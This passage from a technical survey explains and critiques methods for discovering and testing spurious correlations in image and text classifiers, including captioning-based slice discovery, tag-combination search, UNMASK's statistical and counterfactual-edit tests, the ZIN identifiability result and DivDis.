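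The reader still has to infer the spurious correlation from a keyword that names its exceptions. For blond people in CelebA, the top keyword is "man", from which the reader has to work out that the classifier associates blond hair with women. Kim and colleagues point this out themselves.

Because a captioning model isn't limited to a fixed list of words, Bias-to-Text can find keywords that nobody would have thought to list. Kim and colleagues tried it on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from countries with different incomes. The keyword for misclassified wardrobes was "cave", because wardrobes in poorer countries often stood in dark rooms. In ImageNet, the keyword for ants that CLIP misclassified as bees was "flower".

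In a further test on Waterbirds, Kim and colleagues used CLIP to match each training image to its closest keyword, then used the keywords as group labels for group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 89.9% using the true labels. The keyword labels also matched the true groups much better than labels derived from Domino or from a standard model's confidence, which is more direct evidence that the keywords are right.

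### Sentences about what the mistakes lack

Captions of the errors can only describe what is in the picture, which is a problem if what the errors share is that something is missing. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, and a classifier can learn to rely on the tube. It then misses collapsed lungs in X-rays without a tube, and few people would caption such an X-ray with "no chest tube".

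Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, therefore describe the images that the classifier gets right:

1. Learn a mapping from the classifier's own representation into a shared space of images and text.
2. For one class, average the mapped representations of the correctly classified images and subtract the average for the misclassified ones.
3. Retrieve the 200 sentences closest to this difference from a collection of captions (100 from medical reports).
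4. Give the sentences to a language model, which proposes attributes the classifier may depend on and writes test sentences for each.
5. Score every image against the test sentences. If images with low scores have an error rate at least 10% above that of the class, keep them as an error slice.

For the waterbird class, the retrieved sentences describe a seagull on a dock with boats behind it and a duck swimming in the ocean. For landbirds, they repeatedly mention bamboo forests. Bias-to-Text finds "bamboo" among the misclassified waterbirds, and LADDER finds it among the correctly classified landbirds. Either result could lead a reader to the background, but LADDER's has the advantage of naming the cue the classifier relies on.

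On the X-rays, one of LADDER's hypotheses was that the classifier relied on chest tubes. The classifier found about 98% of collapsed lungs when a tube was present and 31% when there was none.

Some attributes are harder to interpret. LADDER also reports that the bird classifier was right on 97.3% of flying waterbirds and 68.6% of the others. Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto their backgrounds, so there is no obvious reason for flying birds to be over water more often. Flying birds may be easier to recognize. Images may also match sentences about flying partly because they show open sky and sea, in which case "flying" is just a proxy for the background.

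The language model in LADDER uses text rather than images, which keeps the cost low (about $28 in total) and lets LADDER work with any information that someone can write down. Ghosh and colleagues gave it the records attached to mammograms, including the technical headers of the image files. LADDER found a 10-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two formats for storing brightness, a distinction that would be very hard to see in the images.

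### Choosing the words before looking for errors

PRIME reverses Domino's order. A tagging model first lists what it recognizes in every image, such as "grass", "snow" or "branch". PRIME then searches for combinations of tags on which the classifier does badly. A set of tags $S$ counts as a failure mode of class $c$ if at least $s$ images have all the tags and

$$A(S) \le A_c - a, \qquad A(S \setminus \{t\}) \ge A(S) + b_{|S|} \;\text{ for every } t \in S,$$

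where $A(S)$ is the accuracy on those images, $A_c$ is the accuracy on the whole class, and $a$ is the smallest drop of interest. The second condition keeps descriptions short. If dropping a tag doesn't make the images noticeably easier, that tag doesn't belong in the description. Rezaei and colleagues generally required a gain of 10 percentage points for pairs of tags, 5 for triples and 2.5 for sets of four.

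With 100 tags there are about 4.1 million sets of up to four, which is still manageable. On Living17, a dataset of 88,400 animal photographs in 17 classes, the search took under five minutes and found 132 failure modes. One was black apes hanging from branches, where accuracy fell from 86.23% to 41.88%. On new images, accuracy was 41.18% with all three tags, 55% or 56% with two, and about 70% with one. A method that scores keywords one at a time would detect only part of this drop.

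We still don't know why the classifier fails on these apes. It may have learned that apes sit on the ground, or dark animals among branches may be hard to see. PRIME finds both kinds of failure but doesn't distinguish between them.

HiBug2, by Chen and colleagues, also tags first but chooses the tags more systematically. It asks a vision-language model for attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by showing it pairs of images and asking how they differ. Each attribute has a fixed set of values, and every image (or, in object detection, every object) gets one value for each attribute. HiBug2 then searches combinations of these values. Adding a value to a combination never increases the number of matching images, so once a combination matches fewer than ten, HiBug2 can skip every longer combination that contains it. With four attributes, this made the search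 about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

On photographs of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another vision-language model. An error slice here is a combination of three tags on which accuracy is at least 20 percentage points below the overall figure. Some of these slices are probably due to luck. The ResNet18 was right 78% of the time overall, and a model with that accuracy has about a 5% chance of getting five or fewer out of ten images right. Luck is much less of a problem for PRIME, because on Living17 it required at least 30 images and a drop of 30 points.

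Chen and colleagues suggest comparing several models to tell hard images from failures caused by the data. The worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, but by only 31% among the three bear classifiers. They conclude that the detectors' failures come mostly from the difficulty of the task, and the classifiers' more from the data. The comparison can mislead if all the models learned from data with the same spurious correlation. For example, LADDER found much the same background cues on Waterbirds in classifiers with different architectures and pretraining, although those cues are unrelated to difficulty.

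When Chen and colleagues used the slices to choose 500 extra training images, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% when the images were chosen at random.

### Relations between objects

A list of tags can't express how objects relate to each other. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" fit both a bicycle behind a person and a person behind a bicycle. *SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole phrases instead and tests each one on the part of the image where the error happened.

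Their example is a model that detects bicycles. A language model first lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model then describes individual regions of sample images, and the language model looks for recurring attributes in these descriptions. If occlusion is one of them, with "by a car" and "by a person" as values, the language model writes the hypothesis "bicycle obscured by a person".

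For every region, SliceLens asks a vision-language model whether the phrase fits, and turns the model's scores for the two possible answers into a number between 0 and 1:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

SliceLens keeps the hypothesis if the detector's error rate rises with $c$. In the example, errors became more common as "bicycle obscured by a person" fitted better. They became less common as "bicycle at night" fitted better, so SliceLens dropped that phrase.

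SliceLens's test is fairly loose. It fits a line within each of many overlapping windows of the data and keeps the steepest slope, which can be steep by chance if the window is noisy. A revised version of the paper, *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), adds a stricter test based on rank correlation. The revised method performed about as well as the original, which is somewhat reassuring.

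Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark from the errors of several detection and segmentation models on about 12,000 images. Experts defined 42 slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning errors to them. SliceLens reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73 on the detection slices. In the December 2025 version of the paper, the best competing method scored 0.31. The revised version adds HiBug2, which scored 0.63, so most of the original lead came from comparing SliceLens with weaker methods. Zhang and colleagues replaced all predictions outside the 42 slices with the correct answers, which makes the benchmark cleaner than real data.

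The revised method does have the clear advantage of producing fewer slices. It produced 102, and 74% of them matched something the experts had defined, while HiBug2 produced 3,666, and 36% matched. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that wrote the revised method's hypotheses, also judged the matches, so it may have favored the style of those hypotheses.

Precision-at-10 was 0.62 when the method used only the difficulties that the language model had listed from general knowledge, and 0.21 when it used only the hypotheses drawn from the data. This smaller result is probably the most important one for spurious correlations. The method works largely because a language model can guess what usually goes wrong in object detection. An accidental correlation in one dataset is much harder to guess, so finding it depends mainly on the hypotheses drawn from the data, which did poorly.

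The revised paper also compares methods on the usual image classification datasets. The table gives precision-at-10, with a 95% correlation for NICO++.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Bias-to-Text | 0.92 | 0.64 | not reported |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Ghosh and colleagues, in contrast, found that LADDER did better than both Domino and FACTS, so the ranking seems to depend on the set-up. These scores don't measure whether the descriptions are accurate, so Domino could score 1.00 on Waterbirds and still attach the wrong phrase to every slice.

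### What the words leave out

The simplest way a description can fail is that the method lacks a word for the feature. Domino can only return phrases from its list. Eyuboglu and colleagues also assume that the text used to train a shared space mentions the features that might be correlated with the label, which won't hold for features that people don't write about. PRIME drops tags that appear on too few images of a class, with thresholds between 50 and 200 images. Only some of the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set are in front of bamboo, so a "bamboo" tag that appeared only on those images would probably fall below the lowest threshold.

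Methods that rely on text can find a spatial pattern only if the text mentions it. Ghosh and colleagues made a set of images in which one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red box, while the other class had the boxes in random places. LADDER identified this cue using captions that described the boxes' positions. It would have missed the cue if the captions had said only "a yellow box and a red box".

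Patterns over time are a bigger gap, since nearly all of these experiments used single images. The exception is Domino's test on recordings of brain activity. In the three examples Eyuboglu and colleagues show, the model did badly on young patients, and Domino found reports that mentioned the patients' age. The words described the patient, not how the signal changed over time.

Faint or unusual image artifacts tend to be described as something more familiar. When Kim and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text on photographs with artificial frost, the keywords included "window", presumably because the pictures looked like views through frozen glass. Someone who took this keyword literally would look for windows instead of frost. The difference in brightness formats on the mammograms was found only because the file headers recorded it.

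The describing model can also share the bias of the model under examination. Kim and colleagues tested CLIP as a classifier on Waterbirds, and it classified only 50.3% of its worst group correctly. CLIP can still be good at naming backgrounds, because it recognizes a forest despite this bias, but it is less reliable when it has to describe the bird.

The highest-scoring keyword for misclassified landbirds is "seagull", at 3.10, ahead of "beach" at 2.45 and "water" at 1.51. Gulls are waterbirds, so this class shouldn't contain any apart from a few labeling mistakes. The captioning model probably produced "seagull" because the images showed a bird over the sea, and CLIP probably gave the word a high score for the same reason. A reader who trusted the keyword would conclude that the labels were wrong and the classifier was right.

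Kim and colleagues draw that kind of conclusion elsewhere. They found the keyword "bee" among ImageNet pictures labeled "fly" and took it as a sign of mislabeling. They may be right, but the caption they show is "a bee on a yellow flower", and their own results suggest that CLIP tends to identify bees in pictures of flowers. Using a different captioning model wouldn't necessarily help, since models trained on similar pictures from the web may well make the same association. All five captioning models that Kim and colleagues tried found "forest" and "beach" on Waterbirds. Such agreement is good evidence if there is no reason to expect the models to share a mistake, but training on similar data makes it much weaker.

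## Testing whether a described correlation is real and the model uses it

Suppose someone suspects that a model relies on negation words to recognize when one sentence contradicts another. That suspicion contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Negation words accompany contradictions in the data. Counting how often they occur with each label can show this.
- The model does worse where the link breaks. Showing this takes the model's accuracy on pairs that contain negation but aren't contradictions, or on contradictions without negation.
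- The model's output changes when only the negation changes. Someone has to edit the negation out, keep everything else the same, and run the model again.

Any of these can hold without the others. A model may not use a strong correlation in its training data. It can do badly on a group for reasons unrelated to the feature that defines the group. For example, PRIME's black apes on branches may be hard to see. A feature can also shift a model's output by a few percentage points without causing any errors.

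### What people conclude from a slice

Researchers who work on slice discovery usually assume that a person who looks at a good slice will see where the model fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with 15 computer science students. The team trained a model to recognize objects in everyday photographs and produced 60 slices of photographs showing airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Twenty slices came from Domino, 20 came from PlaneSpot, and 20 were random samples of the model's errors.

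PlaneSpot, which Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, works on one class at a time. It compresses the model's final-layer activations to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third, and clusters the points. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, so large clusters with high error rates come first.

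Each student saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing the source. A slice appeared as 20 photographs with the model's errors marked. For each slice, the student described one group on which the model seemed to do badly and selected the photographs in that group. Three students saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues had CLIP rank all the test photographs of that class by their similarity to the description, then confirmed up to 40 matches by eye. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these matches was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the class. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses. The last two columns of the table show the results when they changed the comparison or the search.

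| Source of slices | Photographs matching the hypothesis, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses | Correct, compared with the whole class | Correct, with a different search as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant under all three checks, while PlaneSpot's was not significant under any. But even by the main check, about a quarter of the hypotheses from Domino's slices were wrong.

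Johnson and colleagues found no sign that students' hypotheses were more often correct for slices whose photographs clearly had something in common. They measured this coherence by how many of the 20 photographs matched the student's hypothesis. For Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the rank correlation between this number and correctness was 0.06. When at least 15 photographs matched, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall for these two methods. The comparison included fewer than 90 hypotheses, so it could have missed a modest relationship, but it does not support using coherence as a substitute for checking.

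The students also disagreed with each other. All three described the same group for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices (for example, "broccoli on pizza"), and three different groups for 30%. If anything, these figures overstate the agreement, because two annotators compared the descriptions and two descriptions counted as the same if either annotator said they matched.

### A slice made only of failures

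A slice can be coherent and still suggest something false. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If there are 200 such photographs, the model gets 20 of them wrong. A method that looks for errors can return exactly those 20, which form a coherent slice with an error rate of 100%. Anyone looking at that slice would conclude that the model fails on zebras with people, although it does well on them.

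Johnson and colleagues suspect that this explains their result. They think it happens because a method that favors errors tends to leave out the correctly classified members of a group. Showing people more of the slice wouldn't help, because the missing photographs aren't in it.

A description can also be too narrow. If the model fails on all zebras, a slice of zebras with people leads to a hypothesis that is true but misses most of the problem. Plumb and colleagues therefore let several slices together count as finding one true group, since a person who saw "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" could combine them.

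Measuring how often slices are false alarms requires a complete list of the model's true weaknesses, which nobody has for real photographs. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem by generating simple images of shapes and deliberately mislabeling certain combinations in training, so they knew where each model would fail. They could then calculate the share of returned slices that matched no true weakness, but weaknesses planted this way may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

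### Retrieving the whole group

The remedy is to measure accuracy on every example that fits the description, not just a sample of the best matches. In Johnson and colleagues' data, the model recognized 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP placed closest to "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. CLIP probably ranks clear, typical views highest, and those are also easier for the model. That is why the percentages in the table change so much with the method of checking.

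For text, *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find the examples that belong to a group. Its tool, SemSlicer, turns a phrase such as "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question and has a fairly small language model answer it for every example in the dataset. A larger model (GPT-4) first answers the question for eight examples, which go into the smaller model's instructions. Searching for keywords works much worse. In one set of hotel reviews, only 5.9% of the reviews about location contained the word "location".

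Yang, Hong and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 known groups in four datasets. A classifier did significantly worse on seven of these groups than it did overall, and testing it on the examples SemSlicer retrieved for each group identified all seven, with one false alarm. The retrieval was imperfect, with an average F1 score of 71.6%. This score combines the share of retrieved examples that belong to the group and the share of the group that was retrieved. For comments that mention Black people, the toxicity classifier was right 75.0% of the time on the true group and 79.0% on SemSlicer's version, compared with 93.5% on all comments. A gap this large can be detected despite a fair number of retrieval errors, but a gap of two or three points might not be.

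SemSlicer took about 13 minutes to retrieve one group from 6,000 comments, at a cost of $1.70. Crowdworkers would have cost an estimated $432 and may not have been more accurate. When Yang, Hong and colleagues inspected 40 comments that SemSlicer had apparently retrieved by mistake, they judged that 24 did belong to the group and that the human annotators had missed them.

A described group can be tested without a sharp boundary by checking whether errors become more common as examples fit the description better. Zhang and colleagues use this test in GH-ESD. They rejected the plausible hypothesis that an object detector has trouble with very distant cars, because errors didn't rise consistently as the fit improved. They had too few examples to draw a conclusion about cars almost completely hidden by trees.

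### From candidate features to tested correlations

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test all three claims for text classifiers. Most of their experiments use MultiNLI and two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they trained to classify its sentence pairs. Their method starts from the data instead of the model's mistakes:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. Each comes with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example.
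2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o repairs code that doesn't. Merging near-duplicates and dropping faulty code reduces 625 candidates to 172.
3. A statistical test on 70% of the examples looks for associations between each pattern and each label.
4. The patterns that pass must do so again on the other 30%. UNMASK groups those that tend to occur together and keeps the ten best.
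5. A screening step checks whether the trained model predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
6. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of real examples, and UNMASK measures how the model's output changes.

GPT-4o doesn't see the labels in the first step, so it can't tailor its proposals to accidental associations in the sample. UNMASK tests each pattern's code rather than its description, so anyone can rerun the test and get the same result, but the code may not match the description. For example, one of the ten patterns for MultiNLI is described as "contradictory absolute terms cross-sentence", but its code returns true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere".

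### One association in numbers

Another of the ten patterns is a negation word in the second sentence, which UNMASK associates with contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava report that it occurs in 31.6% of contradictions in the held-out data, and that 53% of the pairs containing it are contradictions. With 1,500 held-out pairs divided equally among the three labels, these figures imply roughly this table:

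| | Contradiction | Other labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word | 158 | 139 | 297 |
| No negation word | 342 | 861 | 1,203 |
| Total | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of finding a negation word in the two columns:

$$\frac{158/342}{139/861} \approx 2.86 .$$

Fisher's exact test asks how likely such a table would be if negation and contradiction were unrelated. It keeps the totals fixed, so the number $a$ of contradictions with a negation word has the probability

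$$P(a) = \frac{\binom{500}{a}\binom{1000}{297-a}}{\binom{1500}{297}} .$$

The expected number is 99, with a standard deviation of about 7. The actual number, 158, is about eight standard deviations higher, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

For weaker associations it can be. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 26 of them would succeed by luck even if no pattern had any connection with any label. UNMASK therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among everything that passes. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

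$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha ,$$

and accepts the $k$ smallest. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 516 tests, a single association could pass on its own only with a p-value below 0.0001. Because many were strong, the largest p-value that passed was 0.00399, which implies that at least 42 associations passed.

A p-value doesn't measure the strength of an association, so UNMASK also requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5. Odds ratios are less reliable for rare patterns. The highest of the ten, 10.01, is for pairs with a word like "always" or "every" in the first sentence and one like "never" or "no" in the second. It appears to come from about six held-out pairs, five of them contradictions.

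### Editing the feature out

The 139 pairs in the table that have a negation word but aren't contradictions are exceptions to the correlation. The screening step takes such pairs from the training data and checks whether the model labels them contradictions more often than it does pairs without a negation word. All ten patterns passed on both BERT and RoBERTa. But pairs with negation may differ from other pairs in many ways, and any of these differences could mislead the model.

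To isolate the feature, GPT-4o rewrites pairs with as few changes as possible, removing the pattern but keeping the relation between the sentences. The code confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B then has to classify the new pair without seeing the intended label, and UNMASK discards the edit if the answer is different. For each remaining edit, UNMASK computes

$$\Delta p_j = p_\theta(y \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p_\theta(y \mid x_j),$$

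where $y$ is the label associated with the pattern. It then compares the average change with its standard error in a paired t-test. Pairing helps because each example serves as its own control, so it doesn't matter that some examples are harder than others. A pattern counts as used by the model if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and the p-value is below 0.01.

Removing negation words from 421 examples lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by 7.9 points on average, with p-values around 10⁻⁸. UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same results in all three training runs of each model. All ten patterns had passed the screening on RoBERTa, so predicting a label too often when a pattern is present is weaker evidence that the model uses the pattern than a change in output after an edit.

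Three of the ten patterns are versions of word overlap between the sentences, six involve negation or absolute words, and one is about length, so the nine confirmed patterns are closer to three separate correlations. When an example contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so the drop can't be divided among them.

The pattern that failed on both models is the rare one with the odds ratio of 10. The average drop was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation, but the test had only 27 examples. This result therefore doesn't establish Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that a strong association in the data needn't affect the model, though the claim may well be true in general. Better evidence comes from a negation pattern that BERT used, which had practically no effect on RoBERTa across 78 examples (p = 0.91).

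A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted edits for this task and judged that the right answer had stayed the same in 45. In some of the other five, GPT-4o had softened the claim, for example from "never" to "rarely". If 10% of edits change the right answer to "neutral", a model that correctly follows the change could show an average drop of up to 10 points without relying on the pattern. RoBERTa received the same edits and didn't respond to some patterns, which suggests that changed answers don't fully explain the drops, but they leave some doubt about the smaller effects.

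Edits can also remove too little. In an example from Ravuru and Srivastava, the original second sentence says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. The edited version says they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The code accepts this edit because neither word is on its list, but a model that responds to negation in general could respond to both. The measured drop would then be too small.

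A full run of discovery and editing cost less than $10. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b also found word overlap, negation and length, so GPT-4o isn't essential for finding candidates.

### Toxic comments, film reviews and preferences

On CivilComments, six of UNMASK's ten patterns contained identity terms, although the method was given no information that demographic identities mattered. Together, these patterns covered all eight of the dataset's labeled identities except "male" and "female". A search for the ten single words most associated with toxicity found only insults. The error set of Just Train Twice had shown little sign of these identities.

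All ten patterns affected both models when GPT-4o removed co-occurring patterns together. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine still affected BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava used these nine to form groups automatically, then retrained BERT's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers got with hand-labeled groups. Using single insult words instead of UNMASK's patterns gave 64.8% with this retraining method, but with another method the insult words did better, 69.3% to 66.0%.

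Film reviews gave the opposite result. UNMASK found ten patterns in each of two datasets, nearly all of them lists of words like "excellent" or "terrible", with odds ratios averaging about 5. For the 13 patterns with enough examples to test, having GPT-4o edit the pattern out didn't noticeably change BERT's output. BERT may still use such words, because an accepted edit has to keep a positive review positive, so it presumably replaces "excellent" with other praise that BERT also recognizes.

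Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the discovery steps to RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In the part that tests whether responses stay focused, raters more often rejected responses over 300 words (odds ratio 6.4). In mathematics, they favored responses containing "let me help you solve this step by step" (odds ratio 22.7). In one part of the collection, none of 95 candidates passed, either because there was no spurious feature or because no short line of code could express it. The experiment didn't include a reward model, so the results describe the preferences but don't show that any model has learned them.

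### Someone has to say which feature was intended

None of these tests distinguishes a spurious feature from one the model is supposed to learn. An intended feature would pass them too, since it would correlate with the label, the model would do badly where it was absent or misleading, and removing it would change the output. It would probably score better on these tests than any shortcut.

UNMASK gets this information from the people who run it. The instructions to GPT-4o define the task and ask for patterns that aren't essential to it, and the check on each edit depends on Qwen3-32B's understanding of the same definition. A statistical filter also drops a pattern as "definitional" if it occurs in more than 90% of a label's examples. This rule is rough, and it only just keeps the most common word-overlap pattern, sharing more than two words, which occurs in 88.5% of the pairs where the second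 sentence follows from the first.

Methods that edit an image until the model's answer flips face the same question from the other direction. Delzer and Bender show a face whose classification flips when a watermark becomes more opaque, which suggests a shortcut because the watermark has nothing to do with the task. If the expression had changed instead, the same flip would have been a sign that the model was working properly. (Some flips are uninformative, because tiny changes with no visible meaning can also alter a model's answer.)

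In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a teacher makes this judgment, as in Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation. The teachers include a person, a model trained without the artificial correlation, and a program with a map of where the relevant features are. All three add information that the biased training data lack. The experiments also include a teacher that decides at random, to check that any improvement comes from the judgments and not just from the extra images.

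It isn't always obvious whether a correlation is spurious. On CivilComments, the pattern with the largest effect was derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 67 points. UNMASK lists the pattern as a confirmed spurious correlation, but many people would say that calling someone an idiot is part of what makes a comment toxic. On RewardBench2, the strongest association was between raters' approval and a refusal phrase in response to a request for personal information, but the raters may have wanted the model to refuse.

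## What can be done when the data contain no exceptions

When every bird in the training set is on its matching background, as in Waterbirds-100%, a model's mistakes can't reveal the correlation. The model gets some images wrong early in training, but only because they are hard for another reason, such as a half-hidden bird. Retraining on these mistakes, clustering them or describing them in words may help with half-hidden birds, but not with the background correlation.

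Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested existing methods on Waterbirds after removing the two exceptional groups from the training set. Accuracy on the worst test group was 7.0% with standard training, 26.5% with Just Train Twice and 47.1% with group DRO, all below the 50% expected from random guessing. Roder and Schweighofer's standard model got 33.4% on similar data, so the exact figure depends a lot on how the model is trained. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, found that earlier methods, including Learning from Failure, couldn't improve on standard training when the correlation was complete.

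The common approach of asking people to label the examples the model is least sure about may not help either. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails under spurious correlations, because a model that relies on the background is confidently wrong about a waterbird on land.

Counting associations in the data would give the background and the bird the same score. Someone who already suspects that the model relies on the background can still edit it out of a few pictures and see whether the model's answers change.

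### Two datasets with the same numbers

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no method can identify the intended feature from the data alone, even when the data contain plenty of exceptions. They call a feature invariant if its relationship with the label stays the same wherever the data come from, and spurious if that relationship changes.

Their example has two features with two values each. We can think of them as the shape of a digit (0 or 1) and its color (red or green). In 10,000 images, the features would agree with the label this often:

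| | Color agrees with label | Color disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| Shape disagrees | 2,125 | 375 |

Now suppose that half of the images came from each of two sources. At least two different histories could have produced these counts:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First history: shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| First history: color agrees with label | 80% | 90% | 85% |
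| Second history: shape agrees with label | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Second history: color agrees with label | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In the first history, shape is invariant and color is spurious. In the second, it's the other way round. Once the two sources are mixed, the datasets are statistically identical, so a learning method has no basis for treating them differently. A method that relies on color fails on the first, and one that relies on shape fails on the second. Lin and colleagues prove that for nearly any such mixed dataset, there is another possible history in which a feature that was spurious becomes invariant.

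They also trained models on both versions. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimization is the only method in the table that is given the source of each image. It searches for a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every source.

| Method | Knows the sources | Accuracy when shape is intended | Accuracy when color is intended |
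|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each of the first three methods fails on one of the two versions. EIIL does well on the first version because it is biased against whatever the first model learned, which in that version happens to be the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues had seen the same reversal when they changed the amount of label noise.

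### Extra information about where the data came from

The sources don't need labels if other information about each example, such as when or where a photograph was taken, gives a clue to its source. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses this auxiliary information, $Z$, to divide the data into environments. It looks for the division under which the model's current features are least stable, while training the model to use features that remain stable under that division.

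The auxiliary information has to meet two conditions. With $X_v$ for the invariant features, $X_s$ for a spurious feature, $\rho(Z)$ for a division based on $Z$, and $H$ for the remaining uncertainty about the label $Y$, they are

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho .$$

The first condition means that once we know the intended features, $Z$ doesn't help to predict the label. The second means that for each spurious feature, some way of dividing the data by $Z$ changes how well the feature predicts the label. Lin and colleagues prove that, given some further assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN to find the invariant features.

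Under the first condition, $Z$ can't be the label itself or a separate number for each example, because dividing the data that freely can make even the intended feature look unstable. EIIL divides the data in this way. In a test on satellite data, models were trained to recognize types of land cover outside Africa and then tested on data from Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy when it used location and 62.5% when it used climate, compared with 58.3% for standard training. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between location and climate to the fact that climate is directly informative about land cover.

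More auxiliary information helped in a test on CelebA, where the task was to recognize smiles and the spurious feature was the person's sex. With one other attribute as $Z$, worst-case test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for standard training. With seven attributes, including whether the person was young or wore glasses, accuracy was 67.3%. Invariant risk minimization, which used the labels for sex, reached 75.0%.

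A complete correlation always violates the second condition. If the background predicts the label perfectly, then $H(Y \mid X_s)$ is already zero, and dividing the data cannot reduce it. Auxiliary information helps when a correlation is stronger in some parts of the data than in others, but not when it has no exceptions.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, examine how much the environments have to differ. They measure this with a number $\gamma$, which in the simplest case is the largest difference between any two environments in the average value of a spurious feature. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to find the invariant features. If $\gamma$ is above zero and every spurious feature varies enough, the number of examples needed in one of their settings is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$. Halving the difference between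 environments then quadruples the number of examples needed, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

Zhou and colleagues also construct cases where the data contain enough information, but no reasonably fast algorithm can extract it. This result depends on an unproven assumption about computational hardness, and it concerns the worst case, so it may not matter much for ordinary data.

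### Training several answers and asking which is right

If the training data fit two explanations equally well, a method can learn both and leave the choice to a person. DivDis, by Lee and colleagues, does this by training one network with several heads, separate final layers that each give their own answer. The heads are trained to fit the labeled data but to give different answers on a second, unlabeled set of images. One head might then classify by bird and another by background, and a person would need to label only one image of a waterbird on land to see which is right.

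DivDis minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\,\big\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\big\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of each head $f_i$ on the labeled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$, on the unlabeled data. The third keeps each head's mix of predictions close to an expected mix $p(y)$, which prevents a head from labeling every unlabeled image a waterbird.

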